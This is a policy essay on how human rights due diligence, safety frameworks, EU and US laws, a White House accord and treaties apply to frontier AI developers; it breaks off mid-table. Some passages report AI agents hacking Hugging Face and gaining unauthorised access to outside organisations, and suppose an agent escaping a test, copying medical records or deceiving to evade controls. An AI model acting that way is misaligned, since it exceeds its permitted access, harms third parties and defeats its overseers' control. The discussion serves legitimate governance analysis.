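Frontier developers have their own procedure for addressing catastrophic harm, called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

A framework of this kind begins with a short list of catastrophic risks. For each one, the developer defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. The developer then tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold, it adds safeguards or holds the model back. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before releasing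 such a model.

Frameworks address the problem of unknown likelihood. A developer cannot measure how likely a terrorist attack is, but it can measure how much its model helps a person with basic training carry out laboratory steps. A framework's threshold also sets the lower limit that the severity rule lacks. A framework can also require caution when test results are unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's biological threshold.

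Human rights due diligence is much wider than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which tracked risks from biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The framework's severity test resembled Ruggie's and also included whether the harm would be irremediable, but it defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the example above, only the pandemic would have qualified. The fake images would have fallen under ordinary usage rules, and job losses were not a tracked risk.

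Due diligence also calls for a company to consult people outside it who are at risk, give them a way to complain, and repair any harm it has caused them. Safety frameworks generally offer victims nothing. Developers also write their own frameworks and can change them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Guiding Principles contain no exception for what competitors do.

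The Principles may even be stricter about whether to release a model at all. A company that may contribute to harm should take the necessary steps to prevent its contribution, and any remaining harm should be repaired. Since nobody can repair a pandemic, it seems to follow that a developer who cannot reduce the risk of one to something negligible should not release the model. But the Principles give no way to decide what counts as negligible, so a developer would need something like a capability threshold. The Principles' procedure and capability thresholds would work better together, and the Principles let a company combine them as long as the result covers risks to people and not only to the business.

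### UN guidance on AI

The UN human rights office has applied the Principles to technology since 2019 through its B-Tech project. The project produces guidance and other resources for the sector, according to Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. One of its papers, UN Human Rights' *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021), covers harm that comes from how a company makes its money. Advertising that depends on constant surveillance of users is an obvious case, because the harm would persist even if every product worked as designed.

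In the summer of 2025 the office reported to the Human Rights Council on technology companies and AI (A/HRC/59/32). According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* summary, the office recommended due diligence over the whole life of an AI system, complaint procedures and open reporting. It also raised the often exploitative conditions of workers who label data for AI, and asked investors to favour companies that respect rights. These recommendations apply the ordinary steps of the Principles to AI, and none of those in the summary is specific to the most capable models.

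The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, submitted a second report to the same session, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (A/HRC/59/53, 2025). It drew on more than 75 written submissions, interviews and consultations. The report covers governments and companies that buy or use AI without developing it, and mainly "narrow" systems built for particular tasks. The Working Group noted that the responsibility to respect rights also applies to development, but did not work out what it requires of a frontier developer.

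The experts had more advice for business customers. Many businesses buy from the same few developers, so they could share what they learn about a system's faults and press the supplier together. Purchase contracts could require technical documentation, and in high-risk settings the experts wanted transparency to take precedence over trade secrets. They also observed that the small number of large developers limits buyers' choice and often locks them in to one supplier. That weakens the advice, because a group of customers has little leverage if none of them can leave.

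Companies also tend to pass responsibility along the supply chain. The Working Group gives the example of Spain's football league, which had introduced biometric identification in stadiums and was fined over the alleged lack of a data protection assessment. The league contested the fine, arguing that it was not the one processing the data.

### Why market power is not an "adverse impact"

In his November 2026 speech, as AFP reported it, Türk called the way the world governs AI almost mediaeval, with power in the hands of a few tech barons. A year earlier, he warned a UN forum on business and human rights that corporate power was increasingly shaping social change (UN News, *UN rights chief*, 2025). But his own office reads the Principles as not requiring a company to address its market power as such.

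Human rights due diligence does not easily address concentration because it looks for adverse impacts, defined as actions that remove or reduce an individual's ability to enjoy human rights. Owning a third of the world's AI chips is not such an action. No human rights treaty gives people a right to choose between suppliers, and nobody can identify a particular person who loses a right when a company's share rises from 20% to 30%. Due diligence also examines one company at a time, whereas concentration results from what several companies and their customers do.

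A company's use of its power can count as a human rights impact, for example if it cuts off a hospital or changes its terms so that users have to hand over private data. One could argue that extreme concentration is itself a potential impact, because dependence makes such abuses more likely and harder to escape. The Principles cover potential impacts, which companies are usually expected to prevent. But preventing this one would require the company to stop growing or break itself up, and the Principles contain no step for that.

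The Guiding Principles make some allowance for size. A large company should have fuller procedures than a small one, and a company that takes over another inherits its human rights risks. Companies should also not undermine a state's ability to meet its own obligations. A dominant developer that threatened to withdraw its service to stop an investigation would clearly breach that expectation.

### What companies do in practice

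Outsiders cannot watch a company carry out due diligence, so researchers mostly study what it publishes. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. It uses 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked the passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification.

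Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 70%. Discrimination was the risk acknowledged most often, by 41% of the top 100. None of the top 100 acknowledged the risk of companies racing one another at the expense of safety, or "power centralization", the concentration of power and resources in those who own or control advanced AI.

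The team compared this with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts and found no relation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how often companies mentioned it (rank correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). Under the Guiding Principles, severe risks should come first. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI acting against people's goals or values.

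These figures measure what companies acknowledge, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. The definition was also broad enough that a bank's worry about fraud against itself could count. The sample consists of listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish safety frameworks about catastrophic risks and would probably have raised the figure for misalignment. Still, the Principles ask companies to know *and show* that they respect rights, with formal reports where severe harm is possible. A developer whose public documents never mention its most severe risks is failing at least the requirement to show it.

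The Working Group heard something similar in its consultations about businesses that buy AI. Many were still in the early stages of working out how it might affect human rights. Some did better, such as the clothing retailer H&M, which puts every AI project through a checklist and reviews each product again after launch. The Working Group took these examples from submissions and did not audit them.

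There is less evidence about the unlisted developers. Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) reports on an inquiry into the military use of generative AI. Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 to ask about the human rights risks. OpenAI replied a week later, but Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published. The Principles are most demanding about military use, because a company in a conflict should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. Companies should also be ready to respond to concerns raised on behalf of affected people. Anthropic's failure to reply does not prove that it had made no assessment, but it left Amnesty with nothing to examine.

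### Is it only box-ticking?

Critics fear that companies can complete every step without changing what they do. A developer could adopt a policy, pay consultants for an assessment, publish a summary and still release the model on its original date. Ingrid Landau, an Australian labour law scholar, warned of this "cosmetic compliance" in 2019. The company identifies and ranks its own risks, judges its own response, and can withhold details as commercially confidential. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to tell which risk it addressed. Some businesses now use AI to carry out the due diligence itself, and the Working Group has reminded them that they cannot outsource their responsibility.

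In the takeover scenario, due diligence has a more basic weakness than poor paperwork. The staff who carry it out answer to the company's leaders, who may be the ones seizing power.

Defenders of the Principles can reply that an empty process fails the Principles' own standard. A company should publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response is adequate, and it should ask the people affected whether things have improved. Going through the steps also does not automatically protect it from liability. This is a fair reading, but someone has to apply the standard. National Contact Points, offices that governments run under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, come closest to doing this. They accept complaints and offer mediation, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

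A more practical reply is that even poor reporting creates a record that regulators can later improve and enforce. Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting, which began as voluntary disclosure in inconsistent formats. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison is limited because carbon dioxide can be measured in tonnes everywhere, while there is no such unit for damage to privacy or a small chance of a pandemic. The British cuts also came after reporting had become a legal requirement.

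## Laws that turn the expectation into a duty

France was the first country to make human rights due diligence a general legal duty for large companies. Its vigilance law of March 2017 applies to companies that have their registered office in France and employ at least 5,000 people there, or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a vigilance plan. The plan must map risks to people and the environment, and it must cover the company, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers.

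No regulator supervises compliance with the French law. Anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a trade union, can give a company formal notice to comply. If it has not done so after three months, they can ask a Paris court to order it to. Parliament also wanted fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out before the law took effect because it considered the term "human rights" too vague to base a punishment on. Victims can sue for damages, but they must prove that the company's failure caused their injury.

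The first ruling on whether a company's plan was good enough came in December 2023, after a union complained about undocumented workers at subcontractors of La Poste, the French postal group. The court found La Poste's risk map too general and ordered the company to improve it, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. So a judge can act against the box-ticking that critics of the Guiding Principles complain of, though this first ruling came more than six years after the law was passed. The law does not cover frontier developers, because the American ones have their registered offices outside France and Mistral, the best-known French developer, is far too small.

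### The EU Directive and how it shrank

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) extends the French idea to the whole Union. Member states must write it into national law. Companies then have to look for harm to a list of human rights and to the environment, prevent or end it, hear complaints, and report on what they did. The directive also adds a regulator, a supervisory authority appointed by each state that can demand information, investigate and impose fines.

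The EU cut the Directive back before any company had to comply with it. It postponed the first deadlines in April 2025, and in February 2026 *Directive (EU) 2026/470* rewrote much of the rest.

| | As adopted in 2024 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | over €450 million turnover in the EU | over €1.5 billion in the EU |
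| Duties begin | July 2027 for the largest companies | July 2029 for all |
| Ceiling on fines | at least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Liability to victims | a common EU rule | each member state decides |
| Company must reassess its measures | every year | every five years, or after a significant change |

The stated reason was the burden on business. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the Directive's scope was cut by 70%. It cites SOMO, a Dutch research group, which counted 2,907 companies above the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU.

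The change to liability may matter more than the change to the thresholds. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes that each member state will now decide whether a company that breaks the rules can owe damages, and that the EU also dropped its obligation to review how well the liability rules work. States that make companies liable must still ensure full compensation, but a person could be entitled to damages in one country and not in another for the same injury.

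### Would an American developer fall under it?

A company from outside the EU is covered if its net turnover in the EU is more than €1.5 billion for two years in a row, however many people it employs. This has an odd result for AI, where a small staff can bring in a lot of revenue. An American developer with €2 billion of EU sales and 3,000 employees would be covered, while a European developer with the same sales and staff would not.

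Google and Meta are far above the threshold. A developer with worldwide revenue of €15 billion crosses it if a tenth of that comes from the EU, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably will too. The test uses revenue from the year before the last financial year, so sales in 2026 and 2027 may determine which companies have duties in July 2029.

Those duties cover a company's own operations, its subsidiaries, and business partners in its "chain of activities". On the supply side, that chain includes the design, manufacture and supply of parts, and the development of the product or service, so a developer would have to look into its chip suppliers and the contractors who label its data.

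On the customer side, the phrase covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A bank that uses a developer's model to reject loan applicants is not distributing the model, so its conduct falls outside the developer's chain. Even a cloud company that resells access to the model might fall outside, since the wording on distribution refers to a "product" and the developer sells a service.

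Privacy International and other campaigners had asked lawmakers to cover how third parties use and misuse technology, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* had argued that many of the technology sector's worst human rights risks arise after the sale. The University of Oslo's *Sustainability Check* gives surveillance technology as an example. The European Commission must consider by July 2031 whether the definition needs changing.

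The law may also cover design decisions, such as how a company builds an AI system to deal with biased results. BSR, a sustainability consultancy that advises companies, argues that these decisions are part of a company's own operations. BSR wrote this before the law's text was final, but the final version gives the argument some support, because the people whom a company may have to consult include those directly affected by its "products, services and operations". No court has ruled on the point.

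If the Directive covers only the chain of activities, it doesn't help the refused welfare claimant in Ghana, because the ministry is a customer. If it also covers design, the developer's release of an update without checking it for discrimination counts as its own act. Discrimination in welfare is not on the Directive's main list, which mentions unequal treatment only in employment. It could still come under a catch-all for other Covenant rights, if a company is able to abuse the right and could reasonably have foreseen the risk. The Directive covers harm anywhere in the world, so the claimant could then take the concern to a supervisory authority in Europe, which is more than they could do in the United States.

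The Directive is weaker than the Guiding Principles for unlikely disasters. A company begins with a rough scoping of the areas where harm is "most likely to occur and to be most severe", and it needs to examine only those areas in depth. The right to life comes first on the list of rights, but a pandemic with a probability of one in ten million could still be excluded during scoping, because the company considers likelihood from the start.

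### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI models directly. Its strictest duties for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model falls in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

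The developer must notify the Commission of such a model and test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed, although Meta refused in 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which of these are systemic.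 In practice, the code is therefore much closer to a frontier safety framework than the Act's definition suggests.

The Commission prefers to begin with technical talks, but since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has also been able to demand documents, get access to a model, order safeguards, and have a model restricted or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

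The first hard case came from accidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

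The Commission may lack the power to act, however. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of its reach. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when an agent is most likely to escape from a test. The Commission could argue that an agent loose on another company's servers is in the real world, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It could also cite its 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as starting with its first large training run, so once a model is on sale its earlier testing may count. Neither argument works well for a model the developer never releases.

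Staffing is another weakness. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to work on general-purpose models by 2030.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's most rights-centred rules, which cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal would not change the Commission's powers over frontier models.

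### South Korea and three American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has one set of rules for the largest models and another for "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and lending. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. For high-impact uses, companies should try to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but they are not obliged to. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

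California's SB 53 has also applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which makes a company's own promises enforceable. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not cover privacy or discrimination.

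New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (summarised in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further than the others by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this requirement in July 2026 as a first for any state.

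### Rights laws, safety laws and accidents

| Law | Harm it addresses | Applies to frontier developers from |
|---|---|---|
| French vigilance law | human rights, health and safety, the environment | none covered at present |
| EU Directive | listed human rights, the environment | July 2029 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk rules | health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
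| South Korea's AI Basic Act | safety of the largest models, rights in high-impact uses | January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | catastrophic risk | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | catastrophic risk | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | catastrophic risk | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The French law and the EU Directive are rights laws, the three American statutes are safety laws, and the EU AI Act and the Korean law combine the two. Before an accident, this distinction makes little difference to a developer's daily work, because testing a model, securing it and limiting what it can reach are sensible steps whether the aim is to protect the right to life or to prevent a catastrophe.

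Suppose an agent escapes from a test and copies the medical records of a million patients, but nobody is physically hurt. The developer might have nothing to report under California's SB 53, which treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception to get around the developer's controls can also qualify, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The rights laws would cover the incident because exposing the records itself violates privacy.

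The safety laws deal with the risk of a pandemic better than the Directive does. They require a developer to address a catastrophe because of its size, whereas the Directive's scoping exercise could leave it out. They also require the developer to write down in advance what it will do about the danger, including danger from models it uses only internally, which the EU's research exemption may cover.

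The AI Act and the American statutes create no claim for compensation, and the Directive now leaves such claims to member states. The fines are also small next to what developers spend. A fine of three per cent on a €15 billion turnover is €450 million, less than Anthropic spent on computing in a week in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. California's $1 million fine would have covered about 15 minutes of that spending. A recall order would hurt developers far more, at least where customers could manage without the model.

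None of these laws addresses the dominance scenario, since a company can comply with all of them and still own most of the market. In the takeover scenario, the whistleblower rules may be the most useful, because staff are likely to notice a plot first. A foreign regulator also has an advantage in that scenario, because American officials who joined a takeover would not control the AI Office in Brussels.

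### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen company commitments over statutes. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

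The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, after the deadline for hiring auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

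The accord has some advantages over the statutes. It binds all six companies at once, at least politically, and its outside audits start a year or more before those in Illinois. It went from signature to deadlines in about two months, while the EU Directive will have taken five years from adoption to its first duties. The accord could also become law, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

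But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no court or independent regulator can step in if a company ignores an auditor's warning. People outside the companies have no role. The accord is least useful in a takeover that involves officials, because only the White House oversees it.

### The industry's case, and the reply

Companies' most successful argument against these laws has been their cost. The EU accepted that argument when it scaled back the Directive, quoting a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Businesses also argue that compliance produces more paperwork than safety and takes engineers away from the problems the law is supposed to solve. Another complaint is that the rules are inconsistent. In the United States, a developer will soon have to report an incident within 72 hours in New York and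 15 days in California. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly because of such inconsistencies.

Cost is a good argument against these duties for a medium-sized manufacturer with a thousand suppliers, but a poor one for a frontier developer. The American laws reserve their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Most of these companies already write safety frameworks and test their models, so publishing the framework and reporting incidents adds little cost. The state rules are inconsistent, but this is manageable because a developer that meets the strictest deadline meets them all. A single federal law would be a better solution, as long as it imposed duties of its own rather than only removing the state rules.

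Companies also warn that they will keep products out of places with strict rules. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images as well as text, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Users in a small country may well lose access to products this way, but companies have more reason to stay in a market as large as the EU. The EU's AI Act also applies to any developer that sells there, so Chinese companies face the same rules in Europe as their competitors.

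Supporters of binding law can add that it helps the more careful companies. Under a voluntary accord, only those companies bear the burden of stronger safeguards. If the law sets the same minimum for every company, none can cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to go below it. OpenAI's 2025 framework kept open the option of relaxing its own safeguards for that reason.

The objection that rules go out of date is harder to answer. A threshold based on training computation can miss a model that becomes dangerous through better algorithms, or cover a harmless one. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to pass them. SB 53 also lets developers write their own frameworks, which helps the rules keep up with the technology, but a company can comply with the law by following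 a weak framework.

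## Treaties, and proposals to bind companies directly

A legislature can cut back its own statutes, as the EU did with its due diligence Directive before any company had to comply. A treaty is harder to weaken, because a government that has promised others a minimum of protection cannot go below it without breaking the treaty or leaving it. Governments have finished one treaty on AI and human rights, and since 2014 they have been working on another about companies in general.

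### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and the parent body of the European Court of Human Rights. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are not members, helped negotiate it.

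The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. A developer whose model decides welfare claims for a ministry is therefore covered for that work. The state must ensure that the people affected get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. The claimant in Ghana had no such information, but Ghana has not signed the Convention.

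For everything else that companies do, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the Convention's purpose. It can either apply the Convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. The clause was a compromise with the United States and some other negotiators, who wanted to leave companies out unless a state opted in.

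The Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl lists three declarations under the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Norway will apply the principles to private actors. The EU will apply them through its AI Act to companies that sell or use AI in the EU. Ukraine chose to take other measures but did not name them. The United States has made no declaration. If it ratified, it could name its existing laws and the White House accord as its appropriate measures. Other parties could object, but no court could overrule it.

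The Convention has three exemptions. It does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. A test in which an agent escaped and copied medical records would probably not be exempt, so the Convention is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act. But the EU has chosen to implement the Convention through the AI Act, so the uncertainty remains there.

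The Convention comes closer to addressing the takeover scenario than the statutes do. Article 5 requires states to take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers and the independence of judges. However, officials who joined a company in seizing power would almost certainly describe the project as a matter of national security.

Supervision of the Convention is light. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent oversight body at home. No international body hears complaints from individuals, and governments settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The European Court of Human Rights cannot enforce this treaty, although it often cites other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights.

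The Convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, and none of its 27 states has signed separately, so those three will have to come from the 15 members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. If the fifth ratification arrived in mid-December 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

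### The attempt to bind all companies

The UN has twice tried to write binding rules for companies in general. In August 2003 a panel of experts, the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, approved draft Norms that placed duties directly on companies. A company would have had to promote, respect and protect human rights within its "sphere of influence", nearly the same duties that a state has. The UN would have monitored companies, and companies would have had to compensate victims.

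The Commission on Human Rights, the body of governments above the panel, replied in 2004 that it had not requested the draft Norms and that they had no legal standing. Business associations had campaigned against them. Ruggie, who began work on the Guiding Principles the following year, blamed the failure on "doctrinal excesses". The Norms claimed to restate duties that international law already imposed on companies, but international law mostly imposed none. He also thought influence was a poor measure of responsibility, because a company can have influence over people it has done nothing to harm.

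Ecuador and South Africa revived the idea. In June 2014 the Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to set up a working group to draft a binding instrument. China, India and Russia voted in favour. The United States, Japan, South Korea and every EU member then on the Council voted against, so nearly all of today's frontier developers outside China are based in states that opposed the treaty from the start.

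Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty* describes a 2017 paper of "elements", followed by five drafts of the treaty between 2018 and 2023. The elements paper listed obligations for companies, but the first full draft dropped the list and no later draft has restored it.

### What the current draft would do

The negotiators are working from the 2023 draft, with amendments from individual states. In October 2025 the Chair, the Ecuadorian diplomat Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, suggested new wording for several articles in a paper that has no legal status of its own. A blog post, *Linda Wood Reporting From the Eleventh session* (2025), reproduces the paper. Under his Article 6.1, "States Parties shall regulate" the activities of companies within their territory, jurisdiction or control, at home or abroad. Article 6.2 would have states require human rights due diligence.

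The subject of each of these sentences is the state. The draft would turn the state duty to protect into more detailed commitments, but a company would still answer only to national law. The Chair resisted a proposal to replace "shall" with "should" because it would turn an obligation into advice. He also resisted letting states phase in the duty as their resources allow.

The draft would still change a good deal for someone with a claim:

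- The words "or abroad" would settle, for the states that join, the old dispute over whether a home state must control its companies' conduct in other countries.
- A parent company could share liability for abuses in its value chain.
- A court could hear a case that has little connection with its country if the victim has nowhere else to go. Lawyers call this *forum necessitatis*.
- Victims could ask for urgent measures while a case is pending, to prevent harm that is serious or irreparable.

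The urgent measures matter most for the accident scenario. Some participants wanted to limit them to a "serious risk of irreparable" abuse, and the Chair answered that requiring both a serious risk and irreparable abuse would make the measures much harder to obtain. Under his wording, a court could order a developer to suspend a model before anyone had proved what the model did. But somebody must already have a case, and before a first disaster there may be no victim to bring one.

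The same blog post's sceptical introduction points out that the international system can compel states far less than it can compel companies. The treaty would therefore place the duty on states, which are harder to hold to it. A state that joined and passed a weak law would face comments from a committee of experts. The Chair would presumably reply that even a weak law lets a claimant go to court.

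### Who takes part, and where the talks stand

CIDSE, a network of Catholic development agencies that supports the treaty, reported that 63 states took part in the October 2025 round of negotiations (*11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, 2025). Franciscans International reported that only 35 attended a preparatory meeting in May 2026 (*UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*). The marked-up text in the United Nations' *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2024) contains amendments from Chile, Panama, Malawi, Egypt, Cuba, Bolivia and Iran, among others.

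China has taken part in the drafting. The EU attended for years without a formal mandate to negotiate. The United States stayed away from the early sessions, came in 2021 to argue for a different kind of text, and later withdrew from the Human Rights Council's work.

The twelfth session of the UN treaty talks ran from 12 to 16 October 2026 and did not produce a finished treaty. ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026) reports that the Chair had said a year earlier that he wanted to finish within two years. He also planned a further roadmap for 2027. According to ESCR-Net, a network of rights groups, governments still disagree about whether to cover all companies or only transnational ones, how far liability and jurisdiction should reach, and how much sovereignty states should give up. Before the session, CIDSE (2026) urged governments to put substance ahead of speed and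 called the EU's engagement crucial.

One newer proposal is an international court for companies. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reported that the idea had entered the Geneva talks during the session and was gaining ground. The draft treaty does not address AI, but campaigners have begun to name technology companies. In Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, a campaigner listed Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to governments, alongside the oil companies Chevron and Total.

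### The case for duties on companies themselves

Treaties can regulate private companies when governments want them to. Under the international convention on oil pollution, first agreed in 1969, the owner of a tanker is liable for a spill without proof of fault and must carry insurance. National courts apply the rule. So the obstacle to a similar rule on human rights is political, and partly the difficulty of deciding which companies should have which duties.

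Andrew Clapham, a professor of international law in Geneva, made the best-known argument for binding companies directly in his book *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors* (2006). He argued that people hold human rights because they are human, so the wrong done to them is the same whoever commits it. International law has also bound individuals directly since the Nuremberg trials, and UN bodies already expect armed groups that hold territory to respect the rights of the people who live there.

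The leading example is the Tamil Tigers, who ran part of Sri Lanka during its civil war. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, reported in 2006 that the Tigers could not join the Covenant and so had no legal obligations under it. He still thought it right to demand that they respect human rights, because they controlled territory and a population and had a recognisable political structure. He relied on the Universal Declaration's appeal to "every organ of society". In 2013 the UN committee on discrimination against women went further and wrote that armed groups of this kind are obliged to respect human rights.

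The practical reason is that people living under an armed group cannot get protection from a government that has lost control of the area, so if the group has no obligations to them, nobody does. Clapham's approach extends this reasoning to any body with comparable power over people.

Critics doubt that human rights law binds non-state actors, and that it should. Nigel Rodley, a British lawyer who was the UN's expert on torture, argued in the 1990s that human rights govern the relationship between rulers and the ruled, and that criminal law is the better instrument against everyone else. The practice Clapham relies on consists mostly of reports and recommendations, which are not legally binding. No general human rights treaty binds an armed group in the way that the Covenants bind a state. The precedent is fairly good evidence of what UN bodies think reasonable, but weaker evidence of what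 the law is.

### What would an AI provider have to control?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, describes AI companies in the language of government in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). He thinks public debate focuses too much on utopia, extinction and the race between the United States and China, and neglects who gains, who loses and who decides. In his view, power is moving to a few technology firms whose influence rivals that of states, and he fears that a "digital oligarchy" will replace the international institutions of the last century.

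That describes the dominance scenario well, but the 2003 Norms failed because they used influence as their measure. Newspapers and banks have influence too. The argument from armed groups depends on control, and an American constitutional case shows what control by a company looks like.

In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that freedom of speech and religion applied in Chickasaw, a town whose streets and buildings belonged to a shipbuilding company, as they would in any other town. Police had arrested a Jehovah's Witness for handing out religious literature there against the company's wishes. American judges have since applied the ruling narrowly. In 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube, because hosting other people's speech is not something that only governments have traditionally done.

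The table compares an armed group that holds a town with a large AI provider.

| Kind of control | Armed group | AI provider today | What would make the provider comparable |
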